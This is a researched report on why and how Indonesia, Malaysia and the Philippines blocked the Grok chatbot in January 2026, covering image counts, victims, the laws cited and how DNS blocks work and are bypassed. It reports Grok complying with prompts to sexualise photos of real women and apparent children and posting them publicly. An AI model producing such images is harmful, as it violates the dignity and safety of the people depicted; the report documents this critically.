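# The January 2026 blocks of Grok in Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines

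## What Grok was doing and what the three governments did

In January 2026 Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok, an AI chatbot and image generator, because people were using it to make sexual images of real women and children. Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to do so, as Berry reported for the German broadcaster DW in *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images* (2026). All three governments ordered internet providers to cut off Grok, but none made using it a crime. The blocks lasted about 22 days in Indonesia, 12 in Malaysia and 5 in the Philippines. Each government lifted its block after getting assurances from the companies behind Grok.

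xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched Grok in 2023 and gave it image generation in August 2024. In January 2026 xAI also owned X, the social network that used to be Twitter, which X Corp runs. Both companies have been part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket firm, since February 2026.

People could use Grok on X, on its own website or in its own phone app. On X, anyone who tags Grok's account in a post gets a public reply. This version was free to use, according to an Associated Press report carried by Michigan Public (2026). The website and app (together, "standalone Grok") are separate from X, and what a user makes there stays private unless the user shares it.

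The website also produced more explicit images than Grok on X. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European nonprofit AI Forensics, reports that xAI introduced a "Spicy Mode" on the website in August 2025 for adult material, including full nudity. AI Forensics also reviewed about 2,000 user conversations with Grok and found that the great majority of the content showed nudity or sex acts. It also found deepfakes of politicians and images of people who may have been minors. Grok on X mostly stopped at bikinis and underwear, but it set off the scandal because everyone could see the pictures.

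### From a photo to a public reply

When someone posted a picture of themselves on X, another user could reply, tag Grok and type something like "put her in a bikini", and Grok's account would post the altered picture in the same thread. The result is usually called a non-consensual sexual deepfake, which is an AI-made or AI-altered image or video that sexualises a real person who has not agreed to it.

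Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos* (2026) describes the case of Julie Yukari, a musician in Rio de Janeiro. On New Year's Eve she posted a photo of herself in a red dress, in bed with her cat. The next day she saw users asking Grok to strip her down to a bikini, and nearly naked pictures of her were soon circulating on X. When she protested there, copycats asked for more explicit ones.

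Software that undresses people in photographs had existed for years before the blocks, mostly on niche websites and Telegram channels, and it usually took some effort or money to use. On X, Grok was free to use for this, and other users could see the results. AI Forensics found that simple, direct prompts were enough to produce the images.

The practice goes back at least to May 2025. Maiberg (2025), in *Elon Musk's Grok AI Will 'Remove Her Clothes' In Public, On X*, reported for the technology site 404 Media that users were replying to women's photos with the words "remove her clothes" and receiving pictures of the same women in lingerie or bikinis. Gizmodo reported that dozens of users seemed to be doing this, that it had apparently caught on first in Kenya, and that Grok would not produce full nudity. After Maiberg's story, Grok began answering the same request with "I can't help with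 that", according to Digital Camera World's *Remove her clothes*. So xAI could presumably block such requests, at least in that wording, months before the surge.

Whatever xAI changed in May did not last. In August 2025 several civil society and child safety groups warned in a letter that a flood of non-consensual deepfakes was one small step away. Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project, an AI watchdog that signed the letter, told Reuters that this was "basically what's played out". AI Forensics dates the escalation on X to December. DW reported many complaints after an "edit image" button arrived late that month. On 28 December Grok's account posted an apology, machine-written like its other posts, for sexualised images of two girls aged between 12 and 16.

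On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), treats that post as the moment interest surged, and its figures are consistent with this. Grok's account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before the post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, about fourteen times as many. But the new button had appeared only days earlier, so the timing alone doesn't show how much of the increase came from each.

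### Counting the images

All the counts of volume come from outsiders who collected what Grok's account posted on X. They leave out the website and the app.

Reuters did the earliest and smallest count. Its reporters reviewed public requests to Grok over ten minutes around midday US Eastern time on Friday 2 January. They found 102 attempts to put someone in a bikini, most of them aimed at young women. Grok fully complied in at least 21 cases and partly complied in seven more, sometimes stopping at underwear. At least a little over a quarter of the attempts therefore succeeded fully or in part. Reuters said that it could not determine the full scale. Most of the requests had disappeared from X within 90 minutes, so anyone who collected posts days later probably missed some.

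In *Grok Unleashed*, Paul Bouchaud (2026), a researcher at AI Forensics, examined 20,000 images that Grok had posted between 25 December and 1 January. Bouchaud collected the images without filtering by subject and used a Google vision model to estimate who was in each picture, how old they looked and what they were wearing. In 53% of the images, someone wore minimal clothing, such as underwear or a bikini, and 81% of those people looked like women. Bouchaud checked 100 images by hand and got the same proportions.

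Bouchaud's best-known figure is that 2% of the 20,000 images, or about 400, showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger, regardless of what they were wearing. Bouchaud went through these by hand and found 30 that showed young or very young women and girls in minimal attire. A model estimated the ages from faces and bodies, and Bouchaud did not claim that the sample was representative of everything Grok made. Only 6% of the images showed public figures whom the model recognised. Most of the rest probably showed ordinary X users or influencers with small followings.

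The most widely repeated figure came from Genevieve Oh, a researcher who studies social media and deepfakes. She found that Grok's account posted 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January. Bloomberg published the result, and The Star carried it in Malaysia on 8 January in *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026). The top five other websites for such material averaged 79 images an hour over the same period. Bloomberg's wording leaves unclear whether 79 is the average for each site or for all five together. Later figures from Oh in WIRED's *Grok Is Being Used to Mock and Strip Women in Hijabs* (2026) suggest it is for all five, since they put 1,500 images an hour at 20 times the top five's combined output.

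The count of 6,700 images an hour was Oh's, published two days before Indonesia blocked Grok, but some pages credit it to the Indonesian state. Seasia's *Indonesia bars Musk-backed AI chatbot Grok over deepfake images* (2026), for example, says Indonesia blocked Grok after "authorities found" 6,700 images an hour. The Indonesian ministry announced a lack of safeguards as its own preliminary finding.

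Two larger estimates appeared on 22 January, when the blocks in Malaysia and Indonesia were still in force. Conger and colleagues used two AI models to analyse 525,000 images from the first week of January and checked a selection by eye. They estimated that there were at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, or at least 41% of the total. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that researches online hate, drew a random sample of 20,000 images from 29 December to 8 January. According to The Decoder, 12,995 were sexualised, and 101 of those probably showed children. Scaling these figures up to the 4.6 million images that Grok posted in that period gives about three million sexualised images, including about 23,000 of children. The estimate for children is much rougher because it is based on only 101 images.

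Oh estimated that 85% of Grok's images were sexualised, compared with 65% for the Center, 53% for Bouchaud and 41% for the Times. Different definitions explain much of the gap. The Times counted only women and made a conservative estimate, the Center included men, children and anyone in swimwear, and Bouchaud looked only at clothing and mostly at an earlier week. The hourly rates are closer. The Times's 1.8 million images over nine days average about 8,300 an hour, a little above Oh's hourly figure for a single day. Firstpost (2026) reported that Peryton Intelligence, a digital forensics firm, found a peak of nearly 200,000 image requests on 2 January. That is less than half the Times's daily average for images posted, so Peryton was presumably counting something narrower.

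A model cannot determine from a picture whether the person in it consented. The nearest thing to evidence on consent comes from Bouchaud's collection of 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok's account. About 95% were replies, and in 97.5% of those replies, the person tagging Grok had not written the original post. At least a quarter of the posts were image requests, while others were ordinary questions. Even so, the pattern makes it seem unlikely that people were mostly editing photos of themselves.

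### Victims in Southeast Asia

None of these counts includes a figure for Indonesia, Malaysia or the Philippines. Bouchaud found that most posts tagging Grok were in English, followed by Spanish, Portuguese, French, Turkish and Japanese. The evidence from the region consists of individual cases and a few official numbers.

In Indonesia the best-known victims were members of JKT48, a Jakarta girl group. On 4 January the group's management told people to stop making and sharing the images and to delete them, and said it would back legal action by the members if the images were still circulating after 48 hours, according to the blog Tonboriday (2026). The marketing trade publication MARKETECH APAC reported that the warning covered anyone who used Grok to generate images of the members undressed. One member, Freya Jayawardana, later went to the Jakarta police over altered photos of herself and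 named both Grok and a tool called Face Swap. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development lists her complaint in its database of AI incidents as *JKT48's Freya Reports AI-Generated Inappropriate Image Manipulation to Police* (2026).

Azira Aziz, a lawyer based in Malaysia, found that a user, apparently in the Philippines, had prompted Grok to edit her profile picture to show her in a bikini, according to an AFP report in The Express Tribune (2026). Malaysia could block Grok within its borders, but a user abroad could still use it to alter a Malaysian woman's photo and post the result where her friends and colleagues would see it.

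Users also had Grok remove women's headscarves. According to WIRED, an account with more than 180,000 followers replied to a photo of three women in hijabs and abayas (loose robes), telling Grok to remove the hijabs and dress the women in revealing outfits. Grok's account posted a picture of them with bare hair and partly see-through dresses, which drew more than 700,000 views. WIRED's article is evidence of the practice on X in general. It did not give the women's nationality, though Malaysia is often mentioned in connection with the practice. Such a picture can be a serious violation for a woman who covers her hair in public, even if it contains no nudity. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor who heads the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, told WIRED that such edits may fall outside criminal definitions of image-based sexual abuse.

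Malaysia already had a problem with sexual deepfakes. *MAINSTREAMING SEX CRIMES VIA GROK* (Muslim, 2026), a feature for the national news agency Bernama, cites research by Samantha Khoo of the Institute of Strategic and International Studies in Malaysia, which found that removals of AI-generated explicit content rose from 186 in 2022 to more than 1,200 by late 2024. In April 2025 police arrested a teenager in Johor for making and selling sexual images of classmates. The regulator had recorded 17 reports or complaints about Grok itself, counting police reports and social media tags, according to Newswav's *Govt implements temporary ban on AI Grok to protect vulnerable groups* (2026). That is few compared with the millions of images on X, though many victims may never have found their pictures or known where to complain.

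### The three blocks

Malaysia was the first of the three countries to make formal demands of X Corp and xAI. The Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission (MCMC), the country's internet regulator, sent them notices on 3 and 8 January asking for technical safeguards. X Corp answered on 7 and 9 January, mostly by pointing to its tools for reporting posts. The MCMC said that this failed to address risks in the design of Grok itself, according to Bernama's *Temporary Ban On Grok Effective Today* (2026). A 23-year-old American student's account to Bloomberg supported the MCMC's criticism. She said that she and her friends had reported Grok's pictures of her in a bikini and then in dental floss, and that X never replied.

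Indonesia moved faster from warning to block. On 7 January the Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs (Komdigi) said that Grok lacked adequate safeguards against pornography based on real photos of Indonesians, and threatened to block both Grok and X, according to MLex (2026). The Indonesian National Police (2026) said at a press conference the same day that they were investigating deepfakes made with Grok. On 10 January the minister, Meutya Hafid, announced a temporary block on Grok but not on X. Malaysia blocked Grok on 11 January.

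Unlike Indonesia and Malaysia, the Philippines acted after X had announced a restriction on Grok. On 14 January X said that Grok on X would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The next day Henry Aguda, the head of the Department of Information and Communications Technology (DICT), announced a block, which took effect on 16 January.

An internet provider, the company that connects a home or a phone to the internet, can block a site through the domain name system (DNS). DNS turns a site's name into the numerical address a computer needs, and the provider can make that lookup fail or lead somewhere else. A virtual private network (VPN) routes a user's traffic through another network, often abroad, so that local blocks do not apply.

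| Country | Authority behind the block | Announced | In force | Lifted | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | Komdigi | 10 January 2026 | 10 January | 1 February | 22 days |
| Malaysia | MCMC | 11 January 2026 | 11 January | 23 January | 12 days |
| Philippines | DICT | 15 January 2026 | 16 January | 21 January | 5 days |

The Philippines was the last of the three countries to block Grok and the first to lift its block, after xAI promised to remove certain tools. Malaysia lifted its block two days later, after officials met representatives of X, according to Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026).

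Published accounts sometimes get these dates wrong. Muslim's feature dates both the Indonesian and Malaysian blocks to 11 January, while the timeline in AI Forensics' brief dates both to 12 January. Some reports also say Indonesia restored access in January, but the OECD's *Indonesia Blocks Grok AI Over Deepfake Sexual Content Concerns* (2026) still listed the block as current on 27 January, and Indonesia restored access on 1 February.

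Governments elsewhere investigated but left Grok running. By the first week of January, Britain, France and India had all taken up the matter with X or with prosecutors. In the United States, the legal fight was still growing late in the year. AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026) reported that two state attorneys general sued Musk's companies on 23 November 2026, arguing that the companies had avoided safeguards when they designed and launched Grok.

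## The legal powers used to order the blocks

Officials in the three countries relied on rules for websites, telecoms companies and sex offences, and none cited a law written for AI. None of the published accounts of the three orders mentions a judge.

| Country | Who decided | Law or rule officials cited | Warning before the block | Who instructed internet providers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | Communications minister Meutya Hafid | Ministerial Regulation 5 of 2020, Article 9 | Public warning on 7 January | Komdigi |
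| Malaysia | Communications minister Fahmi Fadzil, after a report from the MCMC | Communications and Multimedia Act 1998, section 233 | Written notices on 3 and 8 January | MCMC |
| Philippines | DICT secretary Henry Aguda | Cybercrime Prevention Act of 2012 and Anti-Child Pornography Act of 2009 | Press briefing on 15 January | National Telecommunications Commission (NTC) |

### Indonesia

Komdigi acted under a rule it had written itself, Ministerial Regulation 5 of 2020. The regulation covers "private electronic system operators", which in practice means almost any privately run website, app or online service that does business in Indonesia. An operator must register with the ministry, name a contact person in the country, and give the ministry and the police access to its systems and data on request. It must also monitor its service and keep off it any content that breaks Indonesian law,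 causes "community anxiety" or disturbs public order. If an operator breaks these rules, the ministry can fine it or block its service.

When the ministry demands a removal, the operator has 24 hours to comply, or four if the material is child sexual abuse imagery, terrorist content or something that seriously disturbs public order. These deadlines suit a single post or page. They would have achieved little against Grok in early January, because its account was posting thousands of sexualised images an hour and most of what people made on the website stayed private.

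The ministry has also blocked services simply because they had not registered. In July 2022 it blocked eight, including PayPal, Yahoo and the game store Steam. From February to April 2026 it blocked the login system of Wikipedia and its sister projects for the same reason.

For Grok, Komdigi used a different part of the regulation. Mediana (2026), in *Mengapa Pemerintah RI Menilai Grok Elon Musk Bermasalah?* ("Why does the Indonesian government consider Elon Musk's Grok a problem?"), reported for the Jakarta newspaper Kompas that the ministry relied on Article 9, which requires operators to make sure that their systems do not contain, facilitate or spread prohibited material. Because the article covers facilitation, the company behind an image generator can't escape the rule by pointing out that a user typed the request. Article 9 let the ministry block Grok without deciding whether Grok,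 X or the person who wrote the prompt bore the most responsibility under Indonesian law. Wahyudi Djafar of Raksha Initiatives, an Indonesian policy group, told Kompas that this was the hardest question.

The company had little formal warning. On 7 January Alexander Sabar, the Komdigi official in charge of supervising digital services, warned that the lack of safeguards risked serious violations of privacy and of people's rights over their own image. Meutya announced the block three days later. Kompas reported that the ministry had also told X's managers to come in and explain the harm, but mentioned this together with the block, so it seems that Komdigi didn't wait for an explanation before acting. *Pemblokiran Sementara Grok dan Alarm ”Deepfake” di Indonesia* ("The temporary block on Grok and the deepfake alarm in Indonesia"; Ashri, 2026), in the same newspaper, noted that Meutya did not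 specify which Grok services the block covered or when it would end.

Meutya said the aim was to protect women, children and the wider public from fake pornography. In the English version of her statement in Fortune's *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (2026), she called non-consensual sexual deepfakes "a serious violation of human rights, dignity and the safety of citizens". This argument treats the person in the picture as the victim, and it can apply to a bikini picture as well as to a nude one. Indonesia has blocked websites over nudity for years, including Vimeo and Imgur in 2014, but on grounds of public decency.

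Article 9 applies only if material is prohibited, so the argument about consent has to come from other laws. In Mediana's article, Alia Yofira Karunian, a researcher at the PurpleCode Collective, which works on gender and technology, said that using Grok to make intimate images without consent was a form of electronic sexual violence under Article 14 of Indonesia's 2022 law on sexual violence.

On 26 January Meutya told a parliamentary commission that Grok was still under administrative sanctions while the ministry waited for confirmation that it had complied, according to Bernama's *Indonesia Maintains Block On AI Chatbot Grok Pending Compliance* (2026). The ministry had written the rule, decided that Grok had broken it and imposed the penalty, and would decide when Grok had done enough for the penalty to end.

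### Malaysia

Before it acted, the MCMC sent X Corp and xAI notices on 3 and 8 January citing section 233 of the Communications and Multimedia Act 1998, Malaysia's main law on telecoms and online content. The regulator mentioned X Corp's replies of 7 and 9 January, but no separate reply from xAI.

The MCMC rejected those replies because X Corp relied mainly on users to report pictures. A picture can be reported only after Grok has made it and somebody has noticed it. The MCMC wanted Grok to stop producing such pictures, which would also help women who never found out about theirs.

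Two days after the second reply, the MCMC announced the block. It called the block "preventive and proportionate" and said its legal and regulatory work on the case was continuing, according to *MCMC blocks Grok AI chatbot over sexually explicit content* (The Star, 2026). Grok would stay blocked until effective safeguards were in place, particularly for women and children. The regulator was still willing to talk to both companies if they could demonstrate compliance, according to *Grok restricted in Malaysia as X fails to implement safeguards* (Wong, SoyaCincau, 2026).

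The minister decided on the block, and the MCMC issued the order. "After receiving MCMC’s report, I instructed that a temporary restriction be imposed", Fahmi told reporters on 13 January, according to Bernama's *Obscene Content* (2026). He said the restriction covered only Grok and that its length would depend on how far X complied with Malaysian law. He also cited the new Online Safety Act, which is more relevant to the lawsuit Malaysia later announced than to the block.

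The MCMC considered the images unlawful under Section 233, which makes it a crime to send material that is obscene, indecent, false, menacing or grossly offensive with intent to annoy, abuse, threaten or harass someone. The section does not let the regulator block a website. The *Communications and Multimedia (Amendment) Bill* (2024) set the maximum penalty at a fine of 500,000 ringgit and two years in prison, or five years if the victim is a child. It also added explanations of the main terms. Obscene content, for example, may include a "lewd portrayal" that causes disgust.

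The MCMC needed a legal power over internet providers to block Grok, and the reports of its order do not specify which one it used. Fahmi told Parliament on 22 January that the MCMC had directed providers to restrict Grok on websites and mobile platforms, but Newswav's account of his statement does not cite the section of law behind that direction.

The MCMC most likely used section 263 of the same Act. The older wording, in the official 2006 reprint of Laws of Malaysia's *Communications and Multimedia Act 1998* (1998), required licensed companies, including internet providers, to use their "best endeavour" to stop people from using their networks to commit crimes. If the MCMC asked in writing, they also had to help it prevent crimes "as far as reasonably necessary". Foong Cheng Leong, a Malaysian lawyer, said that this allowed the authorities to make providers block any site or platform,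 according to Free Malaysia Today's *MCMC can block Telegram access under its Act, says lawyer* (2023). The MCMC publicly reminded providers of their duties under the section in July 2023, according to Wong's *MCMC wants telcos to be responsible for scams and fake news* (2023).

The amending bill made section 263 much stricter by removing the words "best endeavour" and replacing the request for help with a written notice that a provider must obey. A provider that does not obey commits an offence and risks a fine of up to one million ringgit, three years in prison, or both. AMCHAM Malaysia's *Amendments to the Communications and Multimedia Act 1998 Come into Force*, a notice from the American chamber of commerce there, dates the changes to 11 February 2025. It lists two parts as delayed, on spam and stored communications data, so the stricter duty was probably in force when the MCMC ordered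 the block eleven months later.

Section 263 makes providers help to prevent crimes, including the one defined in section 233. A provider that doubts an order has little reason to resist it, because section 264 protects companies that carry out these duties in good faith. This protection originally covered criminal cases, and the bill extended it to civil ones. Section 263 does not require a judge's approval, a hearing for the blocked service or an end date. Section 272 bars court action against the MCMC over acts done to carry out the law.

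The bill also added section 211A, which lets the MCMC direct a provider of online content to suspend its own service if it breaks the content rules. The provider can make a written submission first. But X and xAI are foreign companies, and Malaysia's licensing system covers platforms with at least eight million users in the country. Fahmi told Parliament that the case was "hybrid", since X is a social network and Grok is an AI application, and that he would reconsider the threshold because harm could still happen below it, Bernama reported. His answer suggests that X fell below the threshold. If so, the MCMC had more direct control over Malaysian internet providers than over the company whose product it wanted to change.

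### The Philippines

The Philippine order passed through three agencies. At a briefing in the presidential palace on Thursday 15 January, Aguda said that his department could not block Grok itself and that internet providers would have to do it, according to The Global Filipino Magazine's *PH gov’t moves to block Grok as officials flag deepfake risks*. On Friday the DICT, acting through its Cybercrime Investigation and Coordinating Center (CICC), formally asked the NTC, which regulates telecoms companies, to have Grok blocked nationwide within 24 hours. Manila Bulletin's *CICC to lift access ban on Grok AI* (2026) reported that the NTC met the deadline. In an AFP report carried by SpaceDaily, CICC head Renato Paraiso said he expected the companies to comply immediately with the NTC's order.

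None of these accounts mentions a formal notice to xAI with a reply deadline, like those Malaysia sent. The company contacted the DICT after the plan became public, according to the Inquirer's *Firm behind chatbot Grok reaches out to DICT amid possible ban*. By then X had announced its restriction on editing pictures of real people.

Philippine officials presented the block as a precaution. Newsbytes.PH's *DICT orders blocking of Grok AI over public safety risks* (2026) quotes Aguda as saying that the President wanted the government to act ahead of potential public harm. Paraiso said that young people could use Grok because it was available to everyone, and that experience in other countries showed that it could produce child pornography. The DICT had recorded no local cases. Aguda said that Grok would stay off until it complied with "fair use policies on the Internet", but he did not tie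 this condition to any law.

The laws that officials cited are a weak basis for the order. The DICT's formal request invoked the Cybercrime Prevention Act of 2012. According to Newsbytes.PH, that Act punishes cybersex with six to twelve years in prison and child pornography offences with twelve years to life. These penalties apply only after a court conviction. They support the claim that someone could commit a crime with Grok, but they don't show that an agency may block it. In a statement after Aguda's briefing, the DICT said it was still working with other agencies to determine what action might be possible under the Act, according to the Inquirer.

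Aguda also relied on the Anti-Child Pornography Act of 2009, according to Delumen (2026), *PH restores Grok access after ban over AI-generated sexual content*, in the FEU Advocate, a student newspaper in Manila. Newswav's *Grok ban stays, barring safeguard measures* reports that the DICT and the CICC both listed it among the laws Grok had violated. But Congress had repealed the 2009 Act in July 2022, replacing it with *Republic Act No. 11930* (Congress of the Philippines, 2022), whose full title states the repeal.

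The DICT could have cited a current law for the part of its case about child sexual abuse images, because the 2022 Act punishes people who produce, distribute, possess or access them. But most of the people in Grok's sexualised images were adult women, and a law about children could not justify a block to protect them. Delumen notes that the Philippines had no comprehensive law on AI and that regulators had to rely on existing child protection and cybercrime laws.

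Section 19 of the Cybercrime Prevention Act required the Department of Justice to block computer data that appeared, on a first examination, to violate the Act. The Supreme Court struck the section down in *Disini v. Secretary of Justice*, according to the International Commission of Jurists' summary, *Supreme Court decision re Cybercrime Prevention Act of 2012* (2014). The challengers argued that the section stifled free expression and allowed unreasonable searches and seizures, according to the text of the ruling published by CYRILLA, a database of digital-rights law.

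Even the government's own lawyer, the Solicitor General, had refused to defend section 19, while defending the rest of the Act. VERA Files' *SolGen's consolidated comment on cybercrime law* (2013) gives the Solicitor General's argument that the section allowed "a form of final restraint on speech without prior judicial determination". In a separate opinion in the case, Justice Brion agreed that the blocking power violated freedom of expression, but supported the parts of the law against cybersex and child pornography.

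The ruling doesn't automatically make the Grok block unlawful. The Court struck down a power of the Department of Justice over particular data, and the Grok order came from a telecoms regulator that may have powers under other laws. The government could also argue that a temporary block is not a final restraint.

The Solicitor General's objection to section 19 applies at least as strongly to the Grok order. Section 19 required an official to find that particular data appeared illegal, whereas the DICT and the NTC blocked an entire chatbot, including its ordinary text answers, although the DICT had recorded no cases in the country. They did so without a judge's approval and cited the same Act that had lost its blocking power. The order looks legally vulnerable unless the NTC had another legal basis that officials did not name in public. It lasted five days, which left little time for anyone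 to challenge it.

### Objections and the governments' answers

Free-speech groups had criticised some of these powers before the Grok scandal. They object that officials can decide by themselves that something breaks the law, and that some of the wording is vague enough to cover political speech. Grok was a difficult case for these groups because the images were hard to defend.

The Centre for Independent Journalism, a Malaysian free-speech group, supported the block in *Yes, Grok has taken steps, but more can be done*, calling it "legitimate, necessary and proportionate in this instance". But it wanted a clear timeline, a published legal basis and oversight by an independent body with members from outside government. It warned that indefinite blocks would restrict lawful speech and cut people off from tools they use for research and debate. It also criticised the government for using both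 the Communications and Multimedia Act and the Online Safety Act against the companies, because it found the law unclear and open to misuse.

The same group had been much harsher about the MCMC four months earlier. ARTICLE 19 and the Centre for Independent Journalism's *Malaysia* (2025) criticises a High Court injunction that the MCMC had obtained against two Telegram channels known for whistleblower-style stories about public institutions. ARTICLE 19, an international free-expression organisation, and the Centre argued that section 233 was too vague to meet international standards and that the authorities regularly used it against speech about race, religion, royalty and the government. They also pointed out that the MCMC was not independent. Fahmi's account of giving the instruction to restrict Grok supports this criticism.

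The Telegram case shows that the MCMC could have gone to court before blocking Grok, but that would not necessarily have satisfied its critics. The MCMC sued the Telegram channels in June 2025 and in September got an injunction that the two groups considered far too broad. Three months would also have been a long wait during the surge. A short emergency block followed by a quick court review would have addressed much of the objection, but section 263 does not provide for this.

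Fahmi had answered the general criticism in December 2025, before the Grok scandal. He told the upper house of Parliament that blocks were a last resort and that almost all the blocked sites involved gambling, pornography or other illegal activity, according to Scoop's *Govt’s website blocks target illegal content, not media organisations, says Fahmi* (2025). He said the MCMC applied section 233 after complaints and a legal assessment, and did not use it against people for criticising the government.

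Freedom House's *Malaysia*, a country assessment by the American democracy group, contradicts part of this answer. It reports that the MCMC ordered providers to block the gay dating app Grindr and the websites of several media outlets seen as critical of the government. Fahmi was describing the sites blocked when he spoke, so both accounts could be accurate about different periods. Even so, the MCMC's record gives critics reason to worry about how it might use the same power after Grok.

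In August 2025 Malaysia's Court of Appeal struck the words "offensive" and "annoy" from section 233 in a case brought by the activist Heidy Quah, according to Amnesty International's *The State of the World's Human Rights; Malaysia 2025*. The government appealed. The ruling has little bearing on Grok, because the MCMC could rely on "obscene" and "indecent", which the court left in place.

ARTICLE 19 and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, had objected to the wide scope of Indonesia's Regulation 5 and its vague definition of prohibited content. When Komdigi blocked Wikipedia's login system in February 2026, the Southeast Asia Freedom of Expression Network and a coalition of Indonesian groups urged the ministry to restore access.

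None of the Indonesian commentators in the two Kompas articles objected to the Grok block. Septiaji Eko Nugroho, who heads the anti-disinformation group Mafindo, wanted Komdigi to block 19 other AI "nudification" apps. According to VOI's *Komdigi Officially Breaks Access to Grok AI*, security specialist Alfons Tanujaya asked who would take responsibility for the harm to women and children if the government left such a service running. Ashri's article reports one complaint of censorship, from Musk.

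Meutya said that the block was within the ministry's rules and authority, according to Ashri. She was probably right under Regulation 5. Sexual deepfakes break other Indonesian laws, so Komdigi did not need the vague category of "community anxiety" to act against Grok. But she did not address the procedural objection that nobody outside the ministry had to check its decision.

In the Philippines, the constitutional criticism appeared in a newspaper column, Manila Standard's *PH's AI ban* (2026), which accuses the government of "bureaucratic overreach" and "Constitutional neglect" and asks how much liberty the block took away. Delumen's report on the end of the block quotes no civil-liberties group. The only campaign group in it, the women's organisation Gabriela, was seeking a wider law against deepfakes and did not comment on the NTC's order.

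Aguda defended the order by telling reporters that people were using AI for child pornography and that the government could not wait. He did not explain why the DICT could order a block without a judge's approval, which the Solicitor General had called unconstitutional in 2013.

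## How the blocks worked on the network and what they missed

Grok ran on its owners' computers abroad, so none of the three governments could switch it off. Internet providers could only stop their own customers from connecting to it. They probably did this mostly through DNS, although none of the official announcements described a method.

### DNS blocking step by step

When someone in Kuala Lumpur types grok.com into a browser, their laptop first requests Grok's address from a lookup server, which usually belongs to the internet provider. Normally the server returns the address and the browser connects.

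Under a DNS block, the provider changes the DNS server's answer. The server can reply that the name doesn't exist or return a false address, according to *SSAC has published SAC127*, ICANN's summary of its security committee's report on DNS blocking. ICANN coordinates the internet's naming system. A false address often leads to a notice page run by the provider or the regulator. Either way, the browser never gets Grok's real address, so it doesn't connect to Grok.

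A phone app also looks up the names of the servers it needs, in the background, so a provider can disable the app by blocking those names. But the app and the website may use different names, so a provider that blocks only some of them can leave one of the two working.

DNS blocking is cheap and simple, and it was routine for Malaysian providers. *DNS Redirection* (Wong, 2024) reports that they blocked 24,277 websites between January 2018 and August 2024, mostly for gambling and pornography. The method is also imprecise, since a block on grok.com blocks access to everything at that domain name.

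Aaron (2026) points out in *SAC127*, a presentation of the committee's report, that the blocked service stays on the internet. Anyone whose lookups bypass the local provider can still connect. A VPN usually sends lookups elsewhere, and some people already use public lookup servers from companies such as Google and Cloudflare.

Malaysia had tried to close this gap before the Grok scandal. In August 2024 Sinar Project, a Malaysian civic technology group, found that a few providers were intercepting lookups meant for Google and Cloudflare and returning the address of the MCMC's own block server. The MCMC wanted every provider to do this by 30 September. Users soon complained that they couldn't reach legitimate services, including the art site ArtStation and Nintendo's online shop. Wong reported that, according to Fahmi, the trade ministry had already asked providers in June to block ArtStation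 over copyright, so the new system had presumably made an existing block harder to avoid.

On 8 September 2024 Fahmi told the MCMC to drop the plan, according to Internet Society's *Malaysia Shelves Web Traffic Re-routing Plan After Censorship Concerns* (2024). People who used outside lookup servers could therefore probably still reach Grok's website after the MCMC blocked it in January 2026.

A government can also pressure the companies that run those servers. Italy had just fined Cloudflare 14 million euros for refusing to block pirate sites on its DNS service, according to Nusca's Fortune newsletter, *Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily block Grok* (2026).

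### Other ways to block a service

Providers can also block by numerical address. Their routers, which pass traffic along, discard anything going to or from a blocked address, whichever lookup server a customer uses. But unrelated websites often share an address, so they can become unreachable too. The Internet Society's *Perspectives on Internet Content Blocking* (2025) compares network blocking to closing a whole street to keep people out of one building, when the street may also serve hospitals, schools and homes. The brief applies the comparison to DNS blocking as well, but it fits address blocking better.

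ISOC Italy (2026), the Internet Society's Italian chapter, prefers DNS blocking because it acts on individual services and costs providers less to run. Long lists of blocked IP addresses can overload routers and slow down everyone's connection. The chapter also sees it as an advantage that experienced users can get around a DNS block, because this limits the damage if a government abuses its power, though a ministry trying to stop sexual deepfakes would presumably disagree.

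The parent organisation, the Internet Society, is more concerned about DNS blocking. Its *Mandated DNS Blocking* (2025) argues that the method's simplicity is misleading. Engineers designed DNS to give consistent answers everywhere, and orders to falsify those answers cause technical side effects and conflicts between legal systems.

Inspecting connections is harder to avoid and more intrusive. The provider installs equipment that examines traffic and cuts off whatever matches a rule. Hall, in a survey of censorship techniques for the Internet Research Task Force, writes that censors often use inspection to recognise a forbidden protocol, or type of traffic. InternetNZ, which manages New Zealand's .nz web names, objects in *To block or not to block* that inspection requires reading all web traffic, including emails and login details. Encryption now hides most of that content from providers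 but often leaves the site's name visible. Inspection could therefore have blocked some people who looked up Grok's address elsewhere, but the providers would have had to buy the equipment and monitor everyone's connections.

Removing an app from app stores requires no change to the network. Apple and Google stop offering the app in one country, which has little effect on other services and costs internet providers nothing. But the government depends on two foreign companies to do this, and the website and the copies already on people's phones keep working.

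South Korea's privacy regulator took a similar step in February 2025, when it ordered the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek to halt new downloads, according to Campaign Asia's *Philippines follows Indonesia, Malaysia to ban Grok over AI deepfakes*. Ashri reported that several US senators asked Apple and Google in January 2026 to remove X and Grok from their app stores. Published accounts of the three blocks mention no such request from Indonesia, Malaysia or the Philippines.

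### What people could still reach

Indonesia's block seems to have let the most through. Komdigi said it had cut off access to "the Grok application", in VOI's translation, but did not explain how. Ashri reported that Kompas got answers from Grok on both Grok's own website and X at 7 a.m. on Monday 12 January, two days after the announcement.

The Guardian also tested access in Indonesia. Grok's website loaded without a VPN and Grok on X still answered Indonesian accounts, but the app failed. Andra (2026) could also use Grok inside X, and wrote in *Grok blocked*, an edition of the newsletter Nusantara Notes, that it was unclear how the government was enforcing the block while X stayed open.

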